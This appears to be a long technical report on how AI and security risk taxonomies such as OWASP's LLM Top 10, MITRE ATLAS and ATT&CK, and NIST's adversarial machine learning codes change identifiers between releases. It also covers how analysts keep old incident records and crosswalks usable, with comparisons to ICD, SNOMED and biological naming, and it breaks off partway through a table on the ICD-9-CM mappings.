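OWASP numbers the entries in its list of language-model risks by rank, from LLM01 to LLM10, so a risk gets a new identifier whenever its rank changes. *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*, a web summary of the 2023 version, lists supply chain vulnerabilities as LLM05 and excessive agency as LLM08. Coralogix, a monitoring vendor, reports that output handling moved from LLM02 in the first list to LLM05 in 2025, when OWASP also renamed it from "insecure" to "improper" output handling. The 2026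 codes follow the order SC Media gives.

| | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Insecure, later improper, output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Meaning of "LLM05" | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |

Suppose a bank's log has one incident marked "LLM05" from each of the three lists. The first concerns a tampered model the bank downloaded from a supplier. In the second, a chatbot's answer contained code, and a customer's browser ran it. That fits OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, defined as too little checking and cleaning of a model's output before it goes to other components. In the third, somebody planted false examples in the training data. The three incidents have different causes and remedies, but a chart of "LLM05" incidents by year would show them as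 one risk.

A year suffix shows which edition an identifier comes from, so "LLM05:2025" can mean only improper output handling. Readers still need a separate table to learn that LLM05:2025 and LLM10:2026 are the same risk. The suffix also doesn't show whether a risk that kept its number kept its meaning. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that prompt injection stayed at LLM01 in 2026 but grew in scope to cover instructions that persist in a system's memory, the wider damage possible through agents, and attacks that cross from one medium to another, such as instructions hidden in an image.

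Ranks help developers with limited time decide what to fix first, and an identifier like "LLM01" includes the rank. However, a list can have both ranks and permanent identifiers. MITRE publishes a yearly Top 25 of the most dangerous software weaknesses, in which every entry keeps its CWE identifier. Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, kept the identifier CWE-79 when it moved from second in 2023 to first in 2024.

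### Position or an arbitrary number

An ICD-10 code shows where a category sits in the hierarchy. J45.0 (predominantly allergic asthma) belongs to J45 (asthma), which belongs to the block J40–J47 (chronic lower respiratory diseases) in the chapter J00–J99. A clerk who knows nothing about asthma can count every case under J45 by cutting each code after three characters, which is very convenient for an organisation that mainly produces totals.

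When a code depends on a category's position, the category cannot move without a new code, and a new category needs a free slot in the right place. When COVID-19 arrived, WHO gave it the code U07.1, in a chapter set aside for special purposes. Anyone who counts infectious diseases by their usual letters, A and B, will miss it. MIT's domain taxonomy also numbers by position, which is how two MIT documents could swap the meanings of 4.2 and 4.3.

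Opaque identifiers avoid both problems because they contain no information about the category. CWE-79 has had several official names since 2008, and different CWE views place it in different hierarchies, but its number stays the same. ATLAS tactics also have opaque identifiers. Lateral Movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to others, usually happens in the middle of an attack, but its identifier is AML.TA0015 because MITRE added it after the others, in October 2025.

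ATLAS identifiers are only partly opaque. Technical Blogs is AML.T0000.002 because it is a sub-technique of AML.T0000. If MITRE moved it under another technique, the code would have to change or become misleading. The file also gives every entry a machine identifier of 32 random-looking characters that doesn't show the parent, but people are unlikely to copy it into an incident report.

The weakness of opaque codes is that people can't read them. A coder who types AML.T0035 instead of AML.T0053 will probably produce another valid code, and nobody will notice. The usual remedy is to store the name beside the code as a check. Eticas instead uses readable words in its web addresses. This prevents such typing errors, but after a rename the old identifier looks wrong even if the meaning is the same.

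### One store of concepts, several lists for counting

ICD-11 uses both kinds of identifier, for different purposes. Its underlying layer, the Foundation, is a large network of diseases, injuries, symptoms and other health conditions. Each entry has a permanent web address that ends in a meaningless number. An entry can have several parents, so oesophageal cancer is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system.

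Such a network is unsuitable for counting, since a death from oesophageal cancer would appear in two totals. WHO therefore derives flat lists from the Foundation, which it calls linearizations. To make one, the editors choose which entries to include and give each a single parent. In the main list, used for mortality and morbidity statistics, oesophageal cancer goes under neoplasms. The editors also set a level of detail, which WHO calls the shoreline. Entries below it have no code of their own and count towards the category above. Finally, the editors add residual categories, "other specified" and "unspecified", so that every case has exactly one place.

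Short codes such as 2B70, the main list's code for oesophageal cancer, belong to the list. If WHO moved oesophageal cancer to digestive diseases, it would need a new code, but its address in the Foundation would not change. WHO also gives each list entry its own address, which contains the release, the list's name and (except for residual categories) the Foundation number. A program can therefore tell from this address which concept the coder meant and which release of which list the coder used.

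MIT's repository is the AI scheme closest to WHO's Foundation. It sorts the categories of other frameworks twice, by cause and by domain, much as two linearizations would. But WHO's editors merge synonyms into one entry, while MIT keeps each framework's version of a risk as a separate item. A leak of personal data therefore appears many times in the repository, with no single number to cite. An AI Foundation would need these entries merged, which would take a great deal of editorial work.

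### Names fixed by a specimen

Biologists have partly solved the same problem for species names. When someone names a species, the codes of nomenclature require them to designate a type, normally a single preserved specimen in a museum or herbarium. The name belongs to whichever group contains that specimen. Biologists can therefore disagree about the group's boundaries and still agree on what the name is attached to.

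When a species is split, its type specimen determines which group keeps the name, but the name alone doesn't show which definition a record used. For a long time, most authorities counted African elephants as one species, *Loxodonta africana*. Many biologists now treat the forest elephant as a separate species, *Loxodonta cyclotis*, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature has assessed the two separately since 2021. Savanna elephants kept the name *L. africana* without a vote because its type specimen falls among them. But a 1995 census that reports *L. africana* may include forest elephants, and a 2023 census probably doesn't. A reader who compared the totals could mistake the narrower definition for a loss of animals.

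The formal author citation doesn't show which boundaries a name refers to. In "*Loxodonta africana* (Blumenbach, 1797)", Blumenbach is the person who published the name, and the citation is the same before and after the split. So careful authors add the source whose boundaries they used, with "according to" or the Latin *sensu* or *sec.* (short for *secundum*). For example, "*Loxodonta africana* according to the 2021 Red List" excludes forest elephants. Matching groups that sources define differently is a problem for crosswalks.

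An AI taxonomy could borrow both devices. A maintainer could name one incident as the fixed reference case for each category, and no later rewording of the category could exclude it. ATLAS publishes case studies, but they illustrate techniques and don't fix what the techniques mean. An animal belongs to one species, but an incident can involve several techniques, so a reference case would need a note on which part of it counts. The second device would take almost no work. "Excessive agency according to OWASP 2026" has the same form as the elephant citation, and the release number identifies which definition is meant.

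### How maintainers number releases

Eticas uses semantic versioning, a software convention in which each release has three numbers. The first rises when a structural change affects identifiers, the second when Eticas adds categories or links to other frameworks, and the third when it refines a definition. Eticas went from version 1.4.0 earlier in 2026 to 3.0.0 by July. Users can see from the change in the first number that identifiers changed and that they had to check old records at least once that year.

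Under this rule, refining a definition changes only the third number, the smallest possible version change. But if the refinement moves events in or out of a category, it distorts a trend more than adding a new category would. The convention allows Eticas to treat such a refinement as a major change, but users have to trust that it does.

ATT&CK has version numbers for the whole catalogue and for each entry in it. MITRE's *Version History* explains that each regular release raises the first number of the catalogue's version and that small corrections raise the second. The step from 19 to 20 therefore shows that a release came out, but not how much changed. The entry for "Application Log Content", a type of data that defenders can monitor, was at 2.0 until April 2026. It went to 3.0 with release 19 and to 3.1 with release 20 in October. If an entry's version is the same in two releases, any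 edits in between were only patches, such as corrected typing errors, so an analyst can probably continue a trend across both. MITRE also keeps past editions of the website, so an analyst can look up the text that a coder had in 2019. Records don't need to store entry versions, because the release is enough to recover them.

ATLAS has switched from version numbers to dated releases. It was at version 5.0.0 in September 2025 and, according to Vectra AI, at 5.4.0 in February 2026. MITRE's own data file now labels the release "2026.07", and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of an earlier release, has "2026.05". The change fits the monthly schedule that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May.

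The new ATLAS file begins with "format-version: 6.0.0". This number describes how the file arranges its data, but it looks like the release after 5.4.0. Citing "ATLAS 6.0.0" therefore doesn't identify the release. ATT&CK has kept the two numbers separate since October 2021, when MITRE began marking each entry with its data format version so that software could check whether it could read the entry.

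A date shows when a release came out but not how much changed. The May and July files both give 27 May 2026 as the date MITRE last modified the collection, so either little changed or that field doesn't record changes to single entries. ATLAS also dates each entry, but techniques as different as searching technical blogs and acquiring public datasets share the date 27 May, which suggests a bulk edit. Because ATLAS doesn't give its techniques version numbers, an analyst has to compare the texts to find out whether a definition changed, which a monthly schedule could require twelve times a year.

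### NIST's new number and new vocabulary

NIST labels editions of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by year, and has changed the document's number more than its title. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft, numbered IR 8269. NIST replaced it in March 2023 with a draft numbered AI 100-2 E2023, and the final edition of March 2025 is AI 100-2 E2025. The draft by Hamin and co-authors, dated 9 November 2026, is SP 2400-102 E2026. A reader who looks only for the next AI 100-2 will miss it, although according to the announcement it builds on the old series.

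Records depend more on the codes inside the document. The 2025 edition introduced an index of attacks and mitigations, in which each attack has a code that begins with "NISTAML". In its bulletin on the draft, NIST describes an "SI Attacks Taxonomy Index" but doesn't mention whether the 2025 codes carry over. Until NIST settles this in a final edition, anyone who uses such a code should write "E2025" beside it. The draft is still open for comment, and it would be useful to ask NIST to keep the old codes or list what replaced each one.

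The draft also replaces AI with SI. On 9 June 2026 NIST (2026) still wrote "AI systems" in a news item on a mathematical proof about their security. By mid-October NIST, NSA and CISA wrote SI throughout, and the names of NIST's and NSA's centres for the subject contained "Super Intelligence". NIST also uses the new term for earlier events. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from November, describes a workshop held in May.

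By the test above, this is a change of name. The October guidance defines SI agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own towards a goal. It sets no minimum level of ability, so the definition covers agents already on the market. Townsend (2026), writing for a security magazine, changed the term back to "AI agents" in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

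This rename is more likely to confuse readers than most, because elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a system far more able than any person. A foreign analyst who reads a count of "SI incidents" could think it covers only a small and alarming subset of AI incidents, when "SI incidents" is the American name for all of them. The draft's web page still lists "artificial intelligence" among its keywords, which helps searchers, but an identifier with neither term in it would have helped more. NIST's "NISTAML" codes were well chosen in this respect, since they refer to machine learning.

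### What to store in a record

A record needs at least the scheme, the release, the identifier and the date of coding. If an analyst had coded the email assistant's leak of customer records in July 2026, the entries might read "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025, LLM01, coded 20 July 2026" and "MITRE ATLAS, 2026.07, AML.T0051, coded 20 July 2026". Both codes stand for prompt injection.

Without the scheme, a code such as "2.1" could belong to many taxonomies. The release matters most when the identifier is a rank or position, but TA0005 shows that opaque codes need it too. An analyst who doesn't know the release should leave the field empty, because the next user can't tell a guess from a recorded fact.

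The date of coding is easy to confuse with the date of the incident. An analyst working through a backlog in 2026 may give a 2023 event a code from a 2026 release, and someone who inferred the release from the event date would then look up the code in the wrong list. When a maintainer publishes no release numbers, the date of coding is the only clue to which version was used. AVID's taxonomy is an undated web page, so a record coded under it can be matched to the right wording only if the record includes the date of coding and somebody has archived the page.

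## Retired, split and merged categories

An analyst who finds "ATT&CK, release 16, T1562.004" in an old incident log can look up what the code meant in that release. To count the incident together with this year's, the analyst also has to find out how the category has changed since. Maintainers retire categories, merge them, split them, move them under new parents and narrow their definitions. Software can update the old records after some of these changes, but others require somebody to reread the incident reports.

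### Which changes software can repair

Suppose a maintainer merges two categories, one for prompt injections hidden in text and one for those hidden in images. Every old record in either category belongs in the merged one, so a program can replace the codes without anyone opening a report. If the maintainer instead splits a single category into text and images, the old code does not determine the new one, and each record has to be recoded from its report.

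Unlike converting old records to new categories, converting new records to old ones is easier after a split than after a merge. A program can convert records from either half of a split because both halves lie inside the old category, but after a merge nobody can tell from the new code which of the two old categories a record would have belonged in.

| Change | What to do with old records |
|---|---|
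| Retirement without a replacement | Leave them under the old code and definition |
| Merge | Let software replace the code |
| Split | Reread each report, or keep the broader category |
| Move under a new parent | Let software look up the new parent, if the record has the detailed category |
| Narrowed definition | Reread each report, since some records no longer fit |

Narrowing a category probably does the most damage, because people don't notice it. A search for the narrowed code still returns records, some of which no longer fit it, whereas a search for a code that has disappeared returns nothing, which at least prompts a question.

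When a subcategory moves to a new parent, a record coded only to the old parent doesn't show whether the incident belonged to the subcategory that moved, so the move affects that record the same way a split would.

### Revoked, deprecated and deleted

MITRE calls an ATT&CK entry "revoked" if another entry replaces it, "deprecated" if it is retired without a replacement, and "deleted" if it is no longer in the data. According to MITRE's *Relationship Types*, a "revoked-by" link connects a revoked entry to its replacement, and both must be of the same type, so a tactic can't replace a technique.

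A revoked code is easy to update. VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, copies the flags into its own database, and its *Information about attack techniques* explains how users can fetch the technique that replaced a revoked one. A deprecated code needs a person to review it. MITRE says that since July 2020 the first paragraph of a deprecated entry's description should in most cases give the reason, but software can't easily interpret that text. A deleted code is the hardest to update, because the analyst has to find an earlier release to learn what it meant.

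MITRE has not always distinguished deprecation from revocation so clearly. Its design guide for ATT&CK (MITRE, 2020) gave combining techniques as one reason to deprecate an entry, but under the current definitions a merge should produce a revocation. A code that MITRE deprecated in those years may therefore have a successor but no link to it.

MITRE also promises in the guide to keep deprecated entries in the data files, although they disappear from the website's menus and matrix. The promise doesn't cover changes to the file format, which can remove a whole type of entry. In October 2025 MITRE deprecated one such type, data sources, which describe the kinds of information defenders can collect. MITRE's *STIX Schema Changelog* schedules their removal for version 4.0.0 of STIX, the format of the data files. Anyone whose records use those entries should keep a copy of a data file from before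 that version.

### What release 19 did to stored records

Release 19, of April 2026, contained nearly every kind of change. The easy changes were in industrial control systems, where MITRE revoked nine techniques and named a replacement for each, so a program can make all nine changes. For example, "Default Credentials" became a sub-technique of a new technique called "Insecure Credentials".

The split of the Defense Evasion tactic made old records hard to reclassify. MITRE now calls TA0005 Stealth and limits it to concealment "without modifying security controls". An old record with only that code could belong to Stealth, to Defense Impairment (TA0112) or to neither, because a smaller number of techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*.

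Records with technique codes fare better. MITRE revoked T1562, Impair Defenses, and merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. It reissued the other sub-techniques under new codes. Most other techniques from the old tactic kept their codes and changed only their tactic.

| Code in the old record | What MITRE did | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| T1562.001, T1562.006 | Merged both into T1685 | Automatic |
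| T1562.004 (system firewalls) | Replaced it with T1686 | Automatic |
| T1562 with no sub-technique | Merged it into T1685 | Automatic, but imprecise |
| T1222 (changes to file permissions) | Kept the code, moved it to Defense Impairment | None needed; look up the tactic |
| T1211 (exploitation for evasion) | Kept the code, narrowed it; T1687 took the rest | Reread |
| TA0005 alone | Kept the code, narrowed it | Reread |

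A replacement link doesn't guarantee that the old and new categories mean the same thing. MITRE's T1562, *Impair Defenses* (2020), covered interference with both firewalls and antivirus programs, and a coder who knew little about an attack could have chosen this general code for a firewall case. The link replaces T1562 with T1685, but a coder starting afresh would choose T1686. MITRE defines T1685 broadly enough that the automatic result is defensible, but the count for T1686 will miss that case.

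T1211 is worse, because MITRE never revoked it. It used to cover any use of a software flaw to evade defences. It is now called "Exploitation for Stealth", and MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) covers attacks that use flaws to stop security processes or disable protections. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a vendor's guide to the change, advises users to decide case by case whether the attacker was hiding or breaking something. That may be hard even with the incident report open. MITRE's short description of T1211 includes exploits that suppress logging, but its definition of Stealth excludes compromising the feeds that monitoring depends on, so two careful coders could classify such an attack differently.

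Software can also get a technique's tactic wrong by reading it from a revoked entry. *Techniques*, a comparison of releases 18 and 19 by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, shows that MITRE changed the tactic on the revoked entry for disabling a system firewall from "defense-evasion" to "stealth", although the replacement technique belongs to Defense Impairment. A program that reads the tactic from the revoked entry will file a disabled firewall under Stealth, so it has to follow the replacement link and read the tactic there.

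### Changelogs and what people still have to do

MITRE published a changelog with release 19, a JSON file listing what changed in each entry, as it had with release 11.1 in 2022. A separate crosswalk, supplied in JSON and as a spreadsheet, was more useful for the split. D3 Security reports that the crosswalk labels techniques with the type of change, such as "Merged into new technique" or "Became new sub-technique". An analyst can have a program apply the merges and send the remaining records to a person. MITRE gave similar labels when it introduced sub-techniques in July 2020. For example, PowerShell was an existing technique that became a sub-technique, while creating a cloud account was "broken out" from a broader technique.

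The labels help only if somebody applies them to the records. Elastic's security software stores the tactic's code and name in every alert, and changing a detection rule affects only later alerts. A search for TA0005 finds both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. Elastic suggests searching for alerts with either TA0005 or TA0112 to cover both periods. This is a sensible approximation, but it misses techniques that moved to other tactics.

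The stored name resolves part of the ambiguity, since an alert with TA0005 and "Defense Evasion" must have been created before its rule changed. The name is not enough without the ID, because MITRE split the tactic only in its matrix for company networks. Its matrix for mobile phones still has a Defense Evasion tactic, TA0030.

Tables that link other schemes to ATT&CK also go out of date. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense updated its table for Amazon's cloud services in late 2024, the old one was more than three years old. In that time MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480, according to the centre's *Best Defense Is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024). Many of those modifications were probably small, but someone had to find out which. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editor that flags each link whose technique has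 changed between releases and shows what changed. A person then reviews the link and marks it as done. The centre's staff maintain these tables professionally and still rely on people for this review, so smaller organisations should not expect to automate it.

### Techniques that came back

MITRE brought back the mobile technique "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means" in release 20, after about four years. Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates* reports an earlier case, in which a technique for abusing a phone's accessibility features returned in release 18 after MITRE had deprecated it in release 7.

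When a retired category is restored, unchanged records from before its retirement become current again without any work. Coders who met the same behaviour in 2024, while the category was retired, had to choose another technique or leave the field empty, so the restored category has a gap that doesn't reflect what attackers did. An analyst can find the affected period from the coding dates but has to reread the incidents to fill the gap.

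Retirement is therefore not always permanent, and an organisation that overwrites old codes when it updates its log may later want them back. Adding the new code beside the old one is safer. MITRE could restore these techniques easily only because it had kept them in its files.

### How CWE steers coders away from a category

CWE keeps every deprecated entry at its old number. For instance, MITRE found that CWE-247 and CWE-292, which both concerned trust in internet domain names, duplicated CWE-350. Both still have a page, with "DEPRECATED" in the title and a sentence that gives the reason. That sentence also directs readers to CWE-350, so someone who finds CWE-247 in an old report can go straight to the current entry.

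CWE can also restrict the use of an entry without retiring it. Each entry has a mapping note that labels its use for classifying actual vulnerabilities as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited. CWE-79, cross-site scripting, is allowed. CWE-20, improper input validation, is discouraged because people often choose it when they know little about a flaw and a more exact entry would fit. Deprecated entries are prohibited, as are the headings that exist only to group other entries for browsing. The notes give reasons and often suggest alternatives.

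Mapping notes let MITRE change how people use a category without changing what it means. Old records under CWE-20 remain correct, if vague, and new records should be more exact. The CWE-20 count will then fall for reasons unrelated to software, so analysts need the dates of mapping notes as much as those of new definitions.

Many categories in AI taxonomies would suit a "discouraged" label. For example, "privacy" and "security" often apply to an incident but are rarely the best description of it. A maintainer could mark such a category as a last resort without changing any existing records.

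### Medicine and biology

SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that clinicians use in electronic health records, has the most detailed rules of the systems here. When its maintainer, SNOMED International, retires a concept, it marks the concept inactive instead of deleting it and records a reason, such as duplicate, outdated, erroneous or ambiguous. It then links the concept to active ones, and the type of link depends on the reason. A duplicate gets a "same as" link, which software can follow. An ambiguous concept, which clinicians may have used for two different conditions, gets "possibly equivalent to" links to the candidates, and a person has to choose between them.

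In the OBO ontologies, a family of shared vocabularies for biology that includes the Gene Ontology, editors never reuse an identifier. They mark a retired term as obsolete and can list substitutes in two fields. The "replaced by" field holds a term that software may substitute automatically, and the "consider" field holds possible substitutes that an expert should check first. When editors merge two terms, the surviving one can keep the other's identifier as an alternative, so a search for either finds it.

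ATT&CK's revoked-by link is equivalent to "replaced by", but MITRE's list of link types contains nothing like "consider". For T1211 and T1687, the information a "consider" link would record was in the separate crosswalk, which a user has to know about. If the main data had a "consider" link, any program that reads ATT&CK could warn that an old T1211 record needs checking.

Biologists call a superseded name a synonym and keep listing it beside the name that replaced it. The palaeontologist Othniel Marsh named the dinosaur *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that the two were the same genus, so the older name took precedence. In 2015 three palaeontologists compared the skeletons again and argued that *Brontosaurus* was distinct. They could revive the name without confusion because it had stayed in the literature and its type specimen still existed.

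Botanists also mark splits by adding *pro parte* ("in part") to a synonym when only part of what an author called by that name belongs to the group under discussion. Readers then know not to transfer every old record. TA0005 would be a good candidate for this mark, since only part of Defense Evasion belongs to Stealth.

### A procedure for an old identifier

These rules suggest a short procedure for updating a record. It works for any scheme whose maintainer keeps old releases.

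1. Look up the identifier in the release that the coder used. If the record has no release, work it out from the date of coding. If there is no date either, flag the record.
2. Look up the same identifier in the current release.
3. If the maintainer has replaced or merged it, follow the link and repeat step 2 with the new identifier, since that one may have changed too.
4. If it is still active, compare the old and new definitions.
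5. Stop if the category has split or narrowed, or if the maintainer retired it without a replacement. Keep the old code and flag the record for rereading.
6. Otherwise, add the new identifier beside the old one, with the new release and the date.

Step 4 is the slowest, but version numbers can shorten it for ATT&CK. Under MITRE's 2020 guide, the first number of a technique's version changes only when the technique's name or scope changes, and a change of tactic counts as a change of scope. A program can therefore skip techniques whose first number is the same and send the others to a person.

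Suppose a company logged an intruder disabling a server's firewall and coded the record "ATT&CK, release 16, T1562.004, TA0005, 3 February 2025". In June 2026 an analyst wants to update the record to release 19.

In release 16 of ATT&CK, T1562.004 meant disabling or modifying a system firewall, and TA0005 meant Defense Evasion. An analyst checking release 19 finds that MITRE has revoked T1562.004 in favour of T1686, an active technique with the same name under the Defense Impairment tactic. The analyst adds "ATT&CK, release 19, T1686, TA0112, 15 June 2026" without opening the incident report.

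If the server ran Windows, the new sub-technique for the Windows firewall, T1686.003, would be more exact. The analyst would have to reread the report to check the operating system, but could reasonably skip that step because T1686 is correct either way.

With only a tactic code, the procedure would have stopped at step 5. The analyst could update the tactic code only because the record also had a technique code, which is a good reason to store the most detailed code available. But a technique code doesn't always determine the tactic. D3 Security points out that MITRE has put some techniques under both Stealth and Defense Impairment.

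If the record had contained T1211, the analyst would have found an active code with no link to follow. Only the comparison in step 4 would have caught the change. A program that checks only for revoked codes would mark the record as up to date.

### Retirement in AI schemes

Slattery and colleagues found that few AI taxonomies describe how their maintainers revise them. Users therefore often have to compare releases to infer what happened to a category. Eticas comes closest to providing a replacement link by redirecting its old category for leaks of personal data to a broader one. A redirect works when a category is merged or broadened, but it would mislead users after a split because a web address can lead to only one page.

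A program can compare two of ATLAS's dated data files and list every identifier that has disappeared, but the comparison doesn't show which category the old records should move to. AVID's web page is undated, and users have no earlier release to compare it with.

Adding a category to MIT's domain taxonomy raises the same problem as splitting one. MIT added a 24th subdomain, for risks from several AI agents interacting, and numbered it 7.6, at the end of its domain, so no other number had to change. But an analyst who had already classified an incident of that kind must have put it in another subdomain, perhaps the one for lack of capability or robustness. That older subdomain lost some of its events even though its number and name stayed the same.

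The AI Incident Database keeps old classification schemes alongside new ones. It lists CSET's first classification of incidents as CSETv0 and the later one as CSETv1, so each annotation stays with the definitions used to make it. This protects old records, but anyone who wants a single data series has to connect the two schemes themselves.

OWASP replaces its whole list of language-model risks with each edition, and it can be hard to tell where a dropped entry went. The 2023 list had an entry for model theft, which covered both breaking in to copy a model and imitating one by sending it many queries. The 2025 list puts imitation through queries under "unbounded consumption", a category mainly about excessive use of computing resources. Records of copied model files have no obvious place there, so an analyst who moved every model-theft record to the new category would be treating a split category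 as if all of it had been merged into another.

OWASP's list has only ten entries, so its maintainers could write a "replaced by" or "consider" line for each dropped risk in an afternoon. The larger AI schemes would take longer, but their maintainers know why they changed each category, and outsiders will often have to guess the reasons years later.

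## Crosswalks between taxonomies

A crosswalk is a table that links the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, or of one release to those of the next. The crosswalk for ATT&CK release 19 was comparatively easy to write because MITRE had made every change itself. Nobody has that knowledge about schemes from different maintainers, such as IBM's AI Risk Atlas and MIT's domain taxonomy, so someone has to compare the definitions, decide how the categories relate, and record those decisions for others to check.

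SNOMED International notes that the same two code systems may need different maps for different uses. A crosswalk for converting records has to be much stricter than one for a search tool, which can include loosely related categories because users can ignore irrelevant results.

### How two categories can relate

A category can be treated as the set of all events that fit its definition. *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies* (Rees, Franz and Sterner, 2026) lists five possible relations between two such sets, and exactly one of them holds for any pair.

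| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example | Nearest SKOS term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same (=) | Every event in one is also in the other | California's and New York's "critical safety incident" | exactMatch |
| Contains (>) | A has all of B's events and others | MIT's subdomain 2.1 and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" | narrowMatch |
| Contained in (<) | B has all of A's events and others | The same two categories in the opposite order | broadMatch |
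| Overlaps (><) | They share some events, and each has others | OWASP's "model theft" of 2023 and "unbounded consumption" of 2025 | closeMatch or relatedMatch |
| Disjoint (!) | They share no events | The OECD's "hazard" and "incident" | None |

If two categories are the same, an analyst can convert records in either direction. If one contains the other, the analyst can convert only from the narrower to the broader. If they only partly overlap, somebody has to reread the incident reports.

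The last column comes from SKOS (the Simple Knowledge Organization System), the World Wide Web Consortium's vocabulary for thesauri and similar lists. SKOS terms are looser than set relations because they describe how well one category can stand in for another in a search. Categories linked by exactMatch are interchangeable in a wide range of searches, and those linked by closeMatch in some. A relatedMatch means only that the two have some connection. An analyst searching for incidents will hardly notice if two "exact" categories differ by one event in twenty, but the difference could matter when measuring a trend.

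SKOS term names are easy to read backwards. "A broadMatch B" means B is the broader category, so the link from IBM's narrow heading to MIT's 2.1 is a broadMatch.

### What to record about each link

Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) report in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* that most crosswalks they have seen are improvised tables, often with only two columns. Such a table doesn't show whether a link means "same" or "vaguely similar", who made it, or whether an expert checked it. SSSOM is a table format with one row for each link and standard columns for this information. The 2022 version had 38 columns for a link, but only four were required: the two identifiers, the relation and the method of matching.

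A record for the IBM and MIT categories might contain the following entries. The people, date and confidence are invented.

| SSSOM field | Entry |
|---|---|
| subject_id | IBM's identifier for "revealing personal information in output" |
| subject_source_version | July 2025 |
| predicate_id | skos:broadMatch |
| object_id | MIT's identifier for subdomain 2.1 |
| object_source_version | Version 4, December 2025 |
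| match_type | HumanCurated |
| author_id | The analyst who compared the definitions |
| reviewer_id | A colleague who checked the result |
| confidence | 0.9 |
| mapping_date | 1 December 2026 |
| comment | MIT also includes inferred private facts and confidential intellectual property |

The fields for version, author, reviewer and confidence are all optional, so a file can meet the standard and still omit most of what a later user needs. The versions matter most, because a change to either scheme can make a link outdated.

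A confidence of 0.9 shows that the analyst had some doubt but not what the doubt was about. In *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned*, Franz, Pier and colleagues (2016) let an expert enter alternatives instead, such as "same or contains". This is more helpful because the next analyst knows which question to settle.

A missing row is also ambiguous, because it can mean that somebody compared the two categories and found no link or that nobody compared them. Matentzoglu and colleagues therefore recommend recording rejected links explicitly. The 24 MIT subdomains and the 67 risks in IBM's atlas make 1,608 pairs, and few people would write a row for each. It would be enough for analysts to list the plausible pairs they rejected and state that they considered all the others.

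### Reversing and chaining links

A set relation is easy to reverse. If MIT's 2.1 contains IBM's heading, then IBM's heading is contained in 2.1. A two-column table is riskier to reverse, because software that treats its rows as equivalent could relabel every 2.1 record as "revealing personal information in output", even one about a leaked trade secret.

Chaining means inferring how A relates to C from a link from A to B and another from B to C. It works for some combinations of relations.

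| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Any relation | A has that relation to C |
| Contained in | Contained in | A is contained in C |
| Contained in | Disjoint | A and C are disjoint |
| Contains | Contained in | They share some events, but the exact relation is unknown |
| Contained in | Contains | Nothing |
| Overlaps | Overlaps | Nothing |

The fifth row causes the most trouble in practice because people often link to broad categories. Suppose a law firm has its own category for leaked trade secrets, which lies within MIT's 2.1. Following the links from IBM's heading to 2.1 and then to the firm's category could misclassify a leak of customers' phone numbers as a leak of trade secrets. Other pairs of categories inside 2.1 might be identical or overlap, so the two links are consistent with all five relations.

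Matentzoglu and colleagues give an example from OxO, a European service for finding links between biomedical terms. A search for "Free limb" returned one direct match, "limb". When they let the search follow links one step further, OxO returned several more good matches, but also an obsolete term and "Extremities", which usually refers to hands and feet. OxO stored its links as cross-references without a relation type, so the software could not stop at links that were only approximate.

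Researchers still chain crosswalks, because making direct links takes a lot of work. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* (phecodes are broad groups of diagnoses for research) describes direct links for 515 codes and links through the older ICD-9-CM for 82,287. The chains include approximate matches as well as equivalent ones. This probably does little harm for groups as broad as "type 2 diabetes", but could be risky for finer categories. SKOS lets software chain exact matches but not close ones, because small differences add up.

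### A crosswalk for every pair, or one hub

Linking each of 12 schemes directly to every other takes 66 crosswalks (12 × 11 ÷ 2). If the maintainers instead link each scheme to one shared list, a hub, they need only 12. After each monthly ATLAS release, somebody would have to review 11 crosswalks without a hub but only one with it. A change to the hub, however, affects all 12 crosswalks.

Every comparison through a hub is a chain, so it loses precision in the same way. MIT's domain taxonomy would be a natural hub for AI risks because it covers so many subjects, but it has 24 subdomains and AIR 2024 has 314 risk types, so each subdomain would contain an average of 13 AIR types. Mapping an IBM risk to AIR 2024 through MIT would therefore give about 13 candidates, with no information about which one matched.

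A hub avoids this loss only if it has a separate category for every distinction any of the schemes makes. Mondo, a shared list of diseases, comes close. Matentzoglu and colleagues report that its editors reconcile its links so that each outside term maps to at most one Mondo term. No AI scheme has a comparable list. A sensible compromise would therefore be to use a coarse hub for searching and write direct crosswalks for the few pairs of schemes whose records people want to convert.

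### From ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM

The best-studied crosswalk of this kind is the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), which US health agencies published to help hospitals and insurers move from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the detailed American versions of the ninth and tenth revisions of the ICD. The country changed over in October 2015. CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) reports about 14,500 diagnosis codes in the old system and 70,000 in the new.

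The GEMs have a separate file for each direction, with an entry for every code in the source system. Three flags describe each match.

| Flag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | The two sides are not equivalent | One old code for microscopic blood in the urine leads to three new ones |
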